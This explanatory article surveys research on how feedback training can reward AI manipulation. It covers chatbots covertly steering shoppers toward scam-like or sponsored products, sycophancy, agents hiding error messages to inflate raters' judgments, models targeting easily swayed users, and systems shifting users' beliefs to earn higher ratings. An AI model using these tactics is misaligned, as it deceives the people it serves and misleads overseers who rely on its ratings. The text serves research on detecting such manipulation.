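# Detecting AI manipulation that human raters and preference models miss

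## What are manipulation and feedback training?

Developers train chatbots partly on people's judgments of their answers. Paid raters pick the answer they prefer, or users press thumbs up or thumbs down, and training then makes the kinds of answers people liked more common. Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or impairing a person's reasoning, often without the person noticing. It is hard to catch during training because a manipulative answer may have already influenced the person judging it.

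Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, staged an exchange of this kind. Participants played a shopper who wants a fitness tracker for no more than $150, and they discussed four unbranded products with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One tracker cost $140 and had 6,500 reviews averaging 4.7 out of 5. Another, which the researchers modeled on online scams, cost $130, had no reviews and was sold only by pre-order on the seller's website. The researchers secretly instructed the chatbot to steer the shopper toward the scam-like product, offering it a notional 100 points if it succeeded and none if the shopper chose the sensible option. Another version of the chatbot also received a list of tactics with sample lines, such as "I really don't think you need to worry about the reviews."

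Over this and two similar shopping tasks, people whose chatbot had only the hidden goal switched to a harmful option in 61% of cases, against 28% for people with a neutral chatbot. (The paper's abstract gives 62% and 36%.) The first group rated their chatbot almost as informative as the second group rated theirs, with averages of 7.89 and 7.92 out of 10. About 87% found it helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one, but with roughly 40 people in each group, that gap could be due to chance. Training a model on those ratings would barely discourage it from steering people toward harmful options. The purchases were hypothetical, so we can't tell from the experiment how many people would have paid for the tracker.

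### Persuasion, manipulation and related terms

Persuasion is any attempt to change what someone believes or does, including by giving good reasons. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) divides it into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making.

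A chatbot that pointed the shopper to the 6,500 reviews would be persuading rationally, but it would be manipulating if it dwelt on how good the new tracker will feel to wear so that the missing reviews never came up. Deception is the form of manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief, for instance by inventing expert praise for the pre-order product. A model that repeats an error from its training data misinforms people without deceiving them. Manipulation doesn't require a false belief. A chatbot might sway the shopper by making them feel guilty about letting a discount lapse, even if every fact it stated were true.

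Coercion changes a person's options, typically through an open threat that leaves them no reasonable way to refuse. El-Sayed and colleagues place it outside persuasion, which a person can at least in theory resist. Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. A sycophantic chatbot with no sponsor or hidden goal would praise the pre-order tracker because the shopper already liked the look of it. Sycophancy overlaps with manipulation when the flattery weakens the person's judgment, and El-Sayed and colleagues list it among the ways a model builds trust that later manipulation can use.

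Rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice, according to the same paper. Its example is a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise and also shames the client's body. A chatbot's answer can also mix the two, and a thumbs up applies to the whole answer.

### Must manipulation be hidden or intended?

Philosophers have no agreed definition of manipulation. One old idea is that it bypasses reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) explains why this definition is either too narrow or too broad. Taken literally, it covers little besides subliminal advertising as people imagine it. It would exclude the chatbot's messages in the experiment, since the shopper read them and thought about them. If the definition is loosened to include any influence that is not strictly rational, dressing well for a job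 interview counts as manipulation.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defend a second account, in which manipulation is hidden influence that the target is unaware of and could not easily notice. Much recent work on AI follows them. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for example, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions toward an objective hidden from that user. Nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips are obvious counterexamples, because people usually notice them and still call them manipulative. Some defenders reply that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden, but a teenager nagging for a new phone doesn't hide that either. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, treat covertness as a good but imperfect proxy for manipulation.

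In a book-buying experiment reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had chatbots push randomly chosen "sponsored" books, and 61% of participants picked one. When the researchers warned people beforehand and labeled the sponsored books, 56% still did, a difference that was not statistically significant. On a strict hidden-influence account, the same sales talk should no longer count as manipulation for people who took in the label, though many apparently did not. It seems odd for that classification to depend on a label that had so little effect on what people chose.

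The third account focuses on how the influence affects the person's mind. Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that to manipulate someone is to try to lead them into a faulty mental state: a false belief, an emotion that does not suit the situation, or attention fixed on the wrong thing. This describes the tracker case well, since the chatbot succeeds by drawing attention away from the reviews. Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, calls this trickery account the most influential, though he rejects it. The account has trouble explaining pressure, because someone who gives in to nagging may believe nothing false and feel nothing inappropriate. Several philosophers therefore define manipulation as trickery or pressure, and a few deny that any definition will cover all the cases.

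Supporters of the third account also disagree about which standard determines whether a mental state is faulty. Some use the manipulator's own standard, which makes manipulation a matter of offering reasons one knows to be bad, while others use an objective standard. The objective standard is far easier to apply to language models because it doesn't require finding out what the model considers a bad reason.

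The same difficulty is greater for intent. Philosophers disagree about whether even human manipulation requires it. Kate Manne describes a woman who makes neglectful relatives feel guilty by giving them lavish presents, without consciously meaning to. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry adds an algorithm that tries out variations of a website and keeps whichever ones raise sales. It may well arrive at designs that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. One response is to look for something like intent in the machine. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll et al., 2023) makes intent one of four axes, along with incentives, covertness and harm. It counts a system as having intent if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behavior affects some objective. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists other ways to establish intent, such as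 looking at the designer's aims or at effects that someone should have foreseen. Klenk proposes that manipulators are careless, meaning that they do not mind whether their influence shows the target any real reasons.

Technical definitions of manipulation differ on whether it requires intent. El-Sayed and colleagues (2024) define manipulative outputs without mentioning intent or secrecy. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), which shares some of the same authors, refers to "deliberately" circumventing a person's capacity to reason. The looser 2024 definition is more useful for feedback training. A model may pick up a manipulative habit merely because raters responded well to it, without anyone planning it, and a test for intent could miss this.

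### Process harm and outcome harm

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm from influence. Process harm is damage to a person's ability to think a decision through, caused by how the influence works. Outcome harm is any bad result of the changed belief or action.

Outcome harm can occur without process harm. Akbulut and colleagues give the example of an AI system that uses sound arguments to persuade someone to eat more healthily, after which the person develops an eating disorder. In their view, the attempt to manipulate the shopper would still be a process harm even if the shopper saw through the sales talk and bought the well-reviewed tracker. Manipulation can even benefit its target, as when a friend uses a guilt trip to keep someone from going back to an abusive partner. Most philosophers would say that something was still wrong with the friend's method, though not wrong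 enough to condemn it. Shlomo Cohen disagrees. He holds that manipulation is not even typically bad, because much ordinary tact depends on it.

Akbulut and colleagues use a model's propensity, meaning how often it uses manipulative techniques, as a proxy for process harm. For outcome harm they use efficacy, meaning how much people's beliefs and behavior change compared with a control group. Across nine studies with 10,101 participants, propensity did not consistently predict efficacy, so counting manipulative phrases in a transcript is a poor way to tell whether anyone changed their mind. Efficacy is also an imperfect measure of harm, because it includes people who changed their minds for good reasons.

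Outcomes matter most to the people affected, and some laws depend on them. The EU's AI Act, for example, ties its ban on manipulative techniques to significant harm. But outcomes are harder to judge in advance. Advice to count calories may help one person and endanger another who is already underweight. El-Sayed and colleagues give this difficulty as one reason to work on the process, which developers can examine before they release a model.

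### How feedback training works

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. This makes it fluent but not especially helpful, so developers train it further. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) outlines a common method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers build a preference model that predicts which answers people will like, then use its scores as the reward when training the language model.

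It begins with sampling. The developer gives the model a prompt and has it produce two or more answers, which differ because the model picks its words partly at random. A rater reads a pair and marks the better one. After many thousands of such comparisons, the developer fits the preference model, usually a language model altered so that it outputs a single number, the score r, for each answer. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons:

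P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. Suppose the preference model gives 2.1 to an answer that promotes the pre-order tracker and 1.0 to a plain comparison of the reviews. The difference is 1.1, and sigmoid(1.1) is about 0.75, so the model predicts that three in four raters will choose the promotional answer. Equal scores would give 0.5. Only the difference matters, so scores of 12.1 and 11.0 would lead to the same prediction.

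Fitting means adjusting the preference model until the formula gives the raters' choices the highest possible probability. If three-quarters of raters pick the sales talk, a well-fitted model will have a gap of about 1.1 between the two answers. The gap will be the same whether the raters were well informed or misled.

In the next step, optimization, the language model answers new prompts, the preference model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the language model drifts from its starting point. Without this or a similar constraint, training tends to produce odd answers that the preference model overrates.

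Best-of-N sampling uses the preference model without retraining the language model. The developer draws N answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Even a modest N can have a large effect. Suppose that one answer in 50 is manipulative and that the preference model scores those answers above all the others. A single draw is then manipulative 2% of the time. With 16 draws, the chance that at least one is manipulative, and is therefore selected, is 1 − 0.98^16, or about 28%. With 64 draws it is 73%. A preference model that scored manipulative answers below all the others would reduce their frequency much faster. With two draws, a manipulative answer would be selected only if both were manipulative, which has a 0.04% chance.

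Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users can replace the comparisons. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used a method that learns directly from answers marked good or bad, with no separate preference model. They collected conversations between the current model and simulated users, trained the model on the ratings, and repeated the cycle with the updated model. Companies have reason to like such data because it costs them nothing and reflects what their customers enjoy. But it matters for manipulation that a user's messages reveal a good deal about the user, while a model usually has no information about a paid rater. Training on user feedback can therefore teach the model to treat different people differently.

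Current training draws on more than human ratings, though Sharma and colleagues say that human feedback still plays a central role. Developers write principles for a model's behavior in documents called specifications or constitutions, and generate training examples from them. Language models also judge some answers against written principles, a method called AI feedback. In mathematics and programming, software can often check the result or run the code, so the reward doesn't depend on anyone's impression of the answer. There is no such check for advice on which tracker to buy or how to handle a quarrel with a friend. Williams and colleagues expect models to learn to exploit AI feedback too, because an AI judge, like a human one, has access to only part of what a model has done.

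## Why can human feedback fail to penalize manipulation?

An answer that influences a rater can also influence the rating they give it.

Suppose a rater compares two answers about the fitness trackers. By the standards the rater held before reading them, the honest answer is worth 6 points and the manipulative one 4. But the manipulative answer makes the missing reviews seem unimportant, which raises the rater's score for it by 3 points, to 7. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, raters who react this way choose the manipulative answer about 73% of the time (sigmoid(7 − 6)). By their earlier standards, they would have chosen it only about 12% of the time (sigmoid(4 − 6)).

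Collecting more ratings only makes the developer more certain of the wrong order. A hundred comparisons would put the figure at 73%, give or take about 9 points, and ten thousand would narrow the margin to about 1 point. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) explains that random variation in raters' states averages out as the data grow, but a shift that pushes many raters the same way does not, and it can enter the preference model. The paper offers its account, which concerns stressful working conditions, as a hypothesis to test, but the arithmetic applies to any shared influence. Checking whether raters agree doesn't catch the problem either, because raters misled by an answer in the same way will agree with each other.

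The ratings would look the same if nobody had been manipulated and the second answer were better by 1 point. Perhaps it changed the rater's score with a good argument, such as a real advantage of the new tracker that the rater had overlooked.

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for a user who repeatedly picks among options and learns from the results. If one option works half the time, but the user mistakes 40% of its failures for successes, the user experiences a 70% success rate. They behave just like a user who judges every result correctly and whose option really does work 70% of the time. An observer who sees only the choices can do no better than guess which of the two users they are watching, however long they watch.

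That proof covers a fixed bias. For confirmation bias, where people discount whatever contradicts their current beliefs, Biechy and colleagues leave open whether choices alone could reveal it. They show that an observer can expose it by deliberately making an option fail several times in a row. A biased user keeps choosing the option after an unbiased one would give up on it. So the problem is relying on ratings alone, since other evidence can sometimes tell the cases apart.

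The tracker example also assumes that the rater started with settled standards, which may not be true. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports an experiment in which 91% of secretly swapped preferences went unnoticed.

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, described the general pattern in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. In his example, someone trying to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many strategies and see which ones work. This approach is harder to use for helping Bob figure out whether he *should* vote for Alice, because no quick measurement shows whether the help succeeded. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't, since it can search through a huge number of strategies. In human feedback, the rating is easy to measure, but whether the rater ended up better informed usually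 isn't.

The 3 extra points in the example could have several causes. The rater may not see everything that matters, or may rate the answer before its consequences appear. The answer may change what the rater believes or cares about. Some raters also like answers that agree with the user. The remedy depends on the cause, because showing raters more information would help when they are missing something important but do little about a preference for agreement.

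### Raters who see only part of what happened

When a chatbot searches the web, its user typically reads the answer and not the pages behind it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyzes feedback from a rater in this position. The rater forms a belief about what probably happened based on what is visible, then scores the answer by its expected value under that belief, so training favors whatever looks best to the rater.

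In one example, an AI agent installs software and the rater reads the log. The agent can add a command that hides error messages. If the installation then fails, the log contains nothing about the installation, just as if the agent had never tried it.

As a made-up example, suppose the installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth 10 points, a failure with a visible error −5, and a failure with a hidden error −10 because it is harder to fix. Not trying is worth 0. Honest logging is then worth 2.5 points on average, and hiding errors is worth 0. But suppose a rater who sees no message thinks there is only a 20% chance that the agent hid a failure, and an 80% chance that it didn't try. The rater scores that log at −2 instead of −10, so hiding errors appears to be worth 4 points on average, more than honest logging. If the rater put the chance of a hidden failure above 50%, honest logging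 would score higher. In Lang and colleagues' simulations of their own version of this task, the switch from hiding errors to honest logging came exactly where their theory predicted.

This failure is called deceptive inflation. A model shows it if, compared with the behavior that would actually be best for the rater, the model's behavior makes the rater overestimate its work more and also looks better to the rater. The definition doesn't require intent.

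The other failure, overjustification, comes from raters who are too suspicious. Suppose an agent installs a package, and a successful installation prints no message by default. If the rater tends to assume that the agent skipped the job, the agent learns to print a long log that the rater would rather not read. Overjustification means making the rater underestimate the work less while lowering the work's real value. It wastes the rater's time, but it isn't manipulation, because the rater ends up better informed. In *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, an interview by Daniel Filan, Emmons, who co-wrote the paper, illustrates both failures with a child who is supposed to be cleaning. A child who wants to go out and play sweeps dirt under the couch, which is deceptive inflation. A child who overjustifies keeps carrying the broom through the living room, where the parents are trying to watch television,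 so that they can see the cleaning is under way.

The main theorem in the paper is that at least one of these failures must occur whenever the behavior that looks best to the rater differs from the behavior that is best. The proof rests on an identity that follows from the definitions:

apparent value − true value = average overestimation − average underestimation

Switching from the truly best behavior to the one that looks best raises apparent value and lowers true value, so the gap between them grows. That gap equals overestimation minus underestimation, so overestimation must rise, underestimation must fall, or both. In the example with hidden errors, the apparent value is 4 and the true value is 0, and all of the difference is overestimation.

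Lang and colleagues assume unlimited comparisons and training that reaches the exact optimum. They also assume that what happened fully determines what the rater sees. The theorem sets no minimum size for either failure, so the inflation could be trivial in a particular case.

Lang and colleagues show that a developer who knows exactly what raters couldn't see can correct for it in some cases but not in others. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent used the command that hides errors. The developer therefore can't infer from the ratings how much the rater would mind the command in that case, even with unlimited data and a perfect model of the rater's beliefs. A learning system could assign a very high value to using the command there and still fit every rating.

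### Answers that change the rater's beliefs or standards

The rater in Lang and colleagues' analysis has fixed values and would object to the hidden error if they learned of it. But the sales talk changes how much weight the tracker rater gives to reviews, even if none of it is hidden.

Standard reinforcement learning uses one fixed function to score everything a system does. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which the scores depend on a person's "cognitive state", which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change that state.

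In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob initially scores this action at −100, but he scores it at +100 once he believes the theories. If training uses his final score, converting him is the best policy even when the system can take only one action. Carroll and colleagues compare ordinary RLHF to this setup because raters judge an answer after reading it. The manipulative answer about the trackers benefits in the same way, since the rater no longer worries about reviews when awarding the 7 points.

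Using the person's original standards instead would put the honest tracker answer first, 6 to 4, but it would also hold people to views they might have had good reason to abandon. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a user who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would encourage those patterns, even if the user would have come to question them.

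They compare eight rules for deciding which of a person's changing judgments should count. Each rule either rewards undesirable influence in some situations or is so cautious that the system often does best by doing nothing. They also point out that Bob's numbers could describe influence that seems welcome. If the conspiracy theories were replaced with a subject that a student dreads at first and later loves, the numbers would stay the same, but most people would call the influence good teaching. So someone has to decide which influences are legitimate, because the scores are the same in both cases.

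These deliberately small examples prove that the failures are possible, but not how common they are. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the system knows how people's preferences change, something no real developer knows. They argue that this strengthens their conclusion, because the problem remains even with perfect knowledge.

### Ratings that come before the consequences

A rater can score advice about a fitness tracker in a few minutes, but a buyer might need weeks to find out that the tracker doesn't work. Ratings collected immediately miss this kind of harm. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets more clicks now but makes users trust the recommendations less later. A system that looks only one step ahead will always choose clickbait, while one that plans further ahead can learn that the lost trust outweighs the extra clicks. They note that avoiding clickbait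 was one of YouTube's motivations for exploring longer planning horizons.

Longer horizons, though, create an incentive to change the rater's views. Suppose that Bob scores each recommendation as he receives it. The system loses 100 points for the first conspiracy theory and gains 100 for each later one, so its total is zero after two recommendations and positive from the third. A system that plans only one or two steps ahead therefore gains nothing by converting him. Some kinds of influence also take many steps, and a system trained over fewer steps never carries them out during training.

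This limits the biased-judge argument. A model that earns its reward one answer at a time has little opportunity to learn how to make someone dependent on it over several months. But short horizons don't protect against the sales talk for the tracker, which changes the rater's mind and earns the reward within a single answer. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive for influence.

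### Raters who like agreement

Raters can also prefer an answer because it agrees with the user, even if it doesn't change what anyone believes. A rater who sees everything and has plenty of time may still choose the more supportive answer.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, trace how this preference passes from raters into a model and suggest two reasons for the preference. A rater may not share the user's mistaken belief but choose the answer that spares the user's feelings, or may share the belief and choose the answer that confirms it. They conjecture that the second effect is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, as with thumbs-up ratings from users, but this is untested.

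Raters don't always prefer agreement, and training can make a model agree with users more or less often, depending on which answers score higher. Shapira and colleagues gave public preference models prompts in which a user expressed a false belief. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, answers that endorsed the belief scored higher on average than answers that corrected it. Best-of-N sampling made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

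A few decisive rejections can also outweigh many narrow wins. The Bradley–Terry formula works with log-odds, which become very large when nearly everyone makes the same choice. Suppose agreeing answers win 60% of the time in nine pairings and only 2% of the time in a tenth, where the flattery is blatant. The nine narrow wins contribute about 3.65 in log-odds and the one heavy loss about −3.89, so agreeing answers get a slightly lower average score. Light training would make them a little less common.

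The effect of heavier training depends more on the highest scores than on the average. Shapira and colleagues show that a few very high-scoring answers can reverse the direction of that effect. Raters who reliably reject blatant flattery may therefore teach a model to avoid it while subtler flattery still earns a reward.

### Small groups of users and high average ratings

The examples so far assume that all raters react alike. If some people are easier to influence than others, good average ratings can hide manipulation of a small group.

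Suppose that 98% of users choose the honest answer over the manipulative one 70% of the time. The other 2% are gameable, meaning that harmful methods can lead them to give positive feedback, and they choose the manipulative answer 95% of the time. A model that always answers honestly wins 68.7% of its comparisons (0.98 × 0.70 + 0.02 × 0.05). If it manipulates everyone, it wins only 31.3%. But if it manipulates only the gameable users, it wins 70.5% (0.98 × 0.70 + 0.02 × 0.95). A developer watching the average would see an improvement of 1.8 percentage points over the always-honest model. Williams and colleagues found that models learned this kind of targeting when trained on feedback from simulated users.

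The strategy works only if the model can tell which users are gameable. Manipulation raises the chance of winning by 90 points (from 5% to 95%) with a gameable user, but lowers it by 40 points (from 70% to 30%) with anyone else. It therefore improves the model's overall chance of winning only when the probability that a user is gameable exceeds 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.90), or about 31%. Because only 2% of users are gameable, the model would need a cue that is about 22 times as common among them as among other users.

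Paid raters working through other people's prompts rarely give the model such a strong cue, so targeting is more likely to come from training on user feedback.

Manipulation that works on most people doesn't require any such cue. The tracker rater's 3-point shift could come from a line that reassures nearly everyone. Emmons told Filan that he and his co-authors deliberately chose a definition of deception that a model can meet through trial and error alone. The model only has to produce some answers that mislead raters and get higher ratings for them, even if it doesn't understand how the rater forms beliefs.

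### Does training find what it rewards?

Even with the incentive established above, a model may never manipulate, because training can reinforce only behavior that the model sometimes produces. In an idealized form of RLHF that Shapira and colleagues analyze, training multiplies the odds of a behavior by a factor that depends on how well it scores compared with the alternatives. With a factor of 10, a manipulative tactic that appears in 2% of answers would rise to about 17%, one that appears in one answer in a million would rise to about one in 100,000, and one that never appears would stay at zero. The penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point makes the factor smaller.

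Simple tactics are therefore the most likely to emerge. Language models learn from text that contains a lot of flattery and sales talk, so they probably produce some of each before any feedback training. An elaborate deception is much less likely to appear by chance, and raters may catch the early attempts. In comments under *What failure looks like*, Christiano makes this point about AI systems that tamper with the cameras people use to monitor them. He argues that most plausible routes to such tampering pass through stages where it leaves hints that even a weaker AI could recognize, and those attempts would earn a low reward. He expects this protection to fail eventually, but quite late.

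A model can write a line like the one telling the shopper not to worry about reviews without first producing partial versions that a rater could catch. The manipulation fits in one sentence, and a rater may give it a good rating the first time it appears.

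## Do people notice when an AI influences them?

A rater who recognized the line about the tracker's reviews as sales talk could mark the answer down. But when researchers had an AI secretly push a product or an opinion, usually fewer than a third of participants said afterward that they had noticed. The rest may have missed the technique, as when an advertisement reads like ordinary advice, or seen it without realizing that it changed their minds. Other people notice manipulation and don't object to it.

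### Why people misreport what influenced them

Psychologists distrusted people's accounts of their own choices long before chatbots existed. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. In their best-known example, shoppers looked at four identical pairs of stockings in a row and said which was best. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its effect when asked. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain such choices by naming whatever cause seems plausible to them.

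The shoppers could see where the stockings lay and knew which pair they had picked, but they didn't realize that the position had influenced their choice. A chatbot user can likewise remember every word of a sales pitch without knowing that it affected what they bought.

Critics have disputed how much this research proves. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed earlier work selectively, and that their data do not hold up once one accounts for participants responding to what they think the experimenter expects. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that people who cite the stocking study against introspection misunderstand what introspection is supposed to reveal. For example, a shopper might truthfully report that one pair felt softer without being able to sense, from a single choice, that its position made it seem so. On this reading,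 the shoppers were not mistaken about their own minds, but interviewing them still wouldn't have uncovered the influence.

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed in 2005 that people will explain a choice they did not make, an effect called choice blindness. Participants looked at pairs of photographs of women's faces and picked the more attractive one. The experimenter then handed them the photograph and asked for their reasons, but in 3 of the 15 rounds used a card trick to give them the face they had rejected. Participants missed 87% of these swaps at the time and 70% in retrospect, according to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*. Some justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that the reasons people gave for swapped and real choices did not differ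 significantly in certainty, emotion or specificity.

*Restoring sight in choice blindness* presents evidence from people's pupils and behavior that they detect swaps they don't report. Perhaps they doubt themselves, or find it awkward to accuse the experimenter. A developer who collects ratings gets only what people report, so this detection doesn't help unless someone finds a better way of asking.

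### Seeing the product but missing the advertisement

In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that worked product placements into its answers. The 179 participants used it for a few short writing and planning tasks, then chatted with it freely. Some saw no advertisements, some saw unlabeled ones, and some saw a small "Sponsored" link below each answer that contained an advertisement. The chatbot advertised products about eight times per conversation.

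Across the advertising groups, between 67% and 88% of people noticed products or brands, but fewer recognized them as advertising. One person felt the chatbot "was just giving suggestions", and others thought the product links were references to credible sources. One participant became suspicious and asked the chatbot whether it was being paid to advertise, and it said no. The chatbot inserted an advertisement wherever one was remotely relevant, so a company that did so less often might be harder to catch. Tang and colleagues asked people whether the chatbot had influenced them but did not track what they later bought, so the experiment is better evidence of whether people notice advertisements than of how advertisements affect them.

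In the book-buying experiment described earlier, Salvi and colleagues measured both what people chose and whether they noticed bias. They randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored and had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose one book. Among people who used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first, 22% chose a sponsored book, about what chance would produce. The share was 27% with a chatbot that displayed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, and 61% with a chatbot instructed to persuade. Only 22% of the people who used the persuasive chatbot said afterward that they had noticed any bias. Those who did could usually identify it, since about 80% of the books they named were sponsored.

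Some of these people must have changed their choice without noticing. If 27 in 100 would have picked a sponsored book anyway, the persuasive chatbot changed the choices of at least 34 in 100. Even if that group included all 22 who noticed bias, at least 12 others did not notice, and the real number is probably higher.

The same calculation does not show that a chatbot instructed to hide its intent redirected anyone without their noticing. This version led 41% of people to a sponsored book, about 14 points more than the neutral chatbot, and 15% reported bias, so in principle everyone it redirected could have noticed. That seems unlikely, but a low rate of noticing does not by itself show that the people who missed the bias were the ones it affected. Hiding its intent also made the chatbot much less persuasive.

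The bias may have been hard to spot partly because much of it was in how the chatbot described the unsponsored books. It added caveats about them or described them briefly and flatly, and these tactics predicted people's choices better than its praise for the sponsored books did. This is a correlation, because Salvi and colleagues did not vary the tactics experimentally. To notice the bias, a reader would have to know what a fair description of the unsponsored books looked like.

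Sabour and colleagues more cautiously counted how many of their 233 participants raised hidden motives in open comments, without asking about them. On the shopping tasks, nobody with the neutral chatbot did so, compared with 13% of people whose chatbot had a hidden goal and 29% of people whose chatbot also had the list of manipulative tactics. The list did not lead more people to harmful options. It may have made the steering more noticeable, though with groups this small the difference between 13% and 29% could be due to chance.

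Other participants in that experiment asked for advice about low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend or criticism at work. When the chatbot had a hidden goal, they switched to a harmful way of coping, such as withdrawing or blaming themselves, in 42% of cases, compared with 13% when it was neutral. Only 8% of those who used the chatbot with a hidden goal mentioned an ulterior motive, compared with 2.5% of those who used the neutral one, and the difference was not significant. People know that sellers want their money, but they may have no similar reason to wonder what a chatbot gains from advice about a friend. The figures on suspicion come from unprompted comments, so they miss anyone who was suspicious but didn't write it down.

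### Seeing the suggestion but missing its effect

Researchers have asked people who used AI writing assistants whether the AI changed their thinking. Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, had 1,506 people write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote alone. Everyone else saw suggested continuations from OpenAI's GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly prompted to favor one side. People with an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue the side it favored. In a survey afterward, 45% of those whose assistant favored social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group.

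Convenience does not fully explain the result. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and even those who spent four to six minutes on the post leaned toward the assistant's side.

Jakesch and colleagues found that 30% of people who disagreed with the assistant noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 10% of those who agreed with it. They also asked whether the assistant had "inspired or changed my thinking and argument". About a third of the people who agreed with the assistant said yes, as did about a fifth of those who disagreed. Many of the rest may have been right that it had not influenced them. The 10-point difference in the survey could arise if only one person in ten changed their answer, and the researchers had no reliable record of what each person thought beforehand.

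Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes two later experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues. The second addressed this problem by recording the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before asking them to write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. People who wrote with a biased assistant moved from their earlier position toward the assistant's, while the control group did not move. Most of those who used the biased assistant still denied that it had influenced their thinking or their arguments. Because the researchers could compare each person's opinions before and after, these denials are harder to explain as accurate reports, although some people surely did keep their earlier opinion.

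In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardized tests. Those who wrote with the AI assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote alone. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of its suggestions. Another group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing, which helped separate the effect of co-writing from the effect of the arguments. Reading the list had a weaker effect than writing with the assistant.

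In one example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view" and the assistant suggested that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment. About three-quarters of participants who had an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Many of the suggestions probably were reasonable individually, but they were biased because they kept favoring the same side.

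It is still unclear why writing with an AI changes people's opinions without their noticing. *Reactive Writers* (2026) found that people with an AI assistant shift from recalling their own ideas to evaluating and elaborating on the ideas it presents. The result may feel like their own work because they are still making judgments throughout. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people might also infer their opinion from what they have just written. If so, someone asked to explain their new view would cite the arguments in their essay, much as participants in the choice-blindness experiment gave reasons for choosing the photograph they had been handed. The experiments were not designed to test these explanations, and they measured opinions only in the short term.

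### Which kinds of manipulation do people recognize?

Some kinds of manipulation are much easier to recognize than others. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 people aged 18 to 29 about 11 manipulative patterns. For each pattern, participants read a manipulative and a neutral reply to the same message, and the interviewer asked whether either felt manipulative or deceptive.

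| Pattern | Share who recognized it |
|---|---|
| Sexual role-play with a 14-year-old | 91% |
| Unrequested product recommendations | 91% |
| Posing as a licensed counselor | 85% |
| Needlessly long answers | 56% |
| Excessive flattery | 50% |
| Using source material without disclosing it | 44% |

The overall recognition rate is uncertain. Shi and colleagues report 83%, but they also say that participants recognized about 7.5 of the 11 patterns on average, which is 68%.

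Participants missed patterns that looked like good service, taking flattery for politeness and long answers for thoroughness. Some paid little attention to tone once they had the information they wanted, and others trusted the AI over their own judgment. In one scenario, a user says they have stopped taking their medication and the chatbot praises their courage. One participant found the reply "heart-warming" but felt deceived after reading the neutral version, which advised talking to a doctor. The Transmitter describes a similar reaction in a larger study, where people often called sycophantic models "objective" or "fair".

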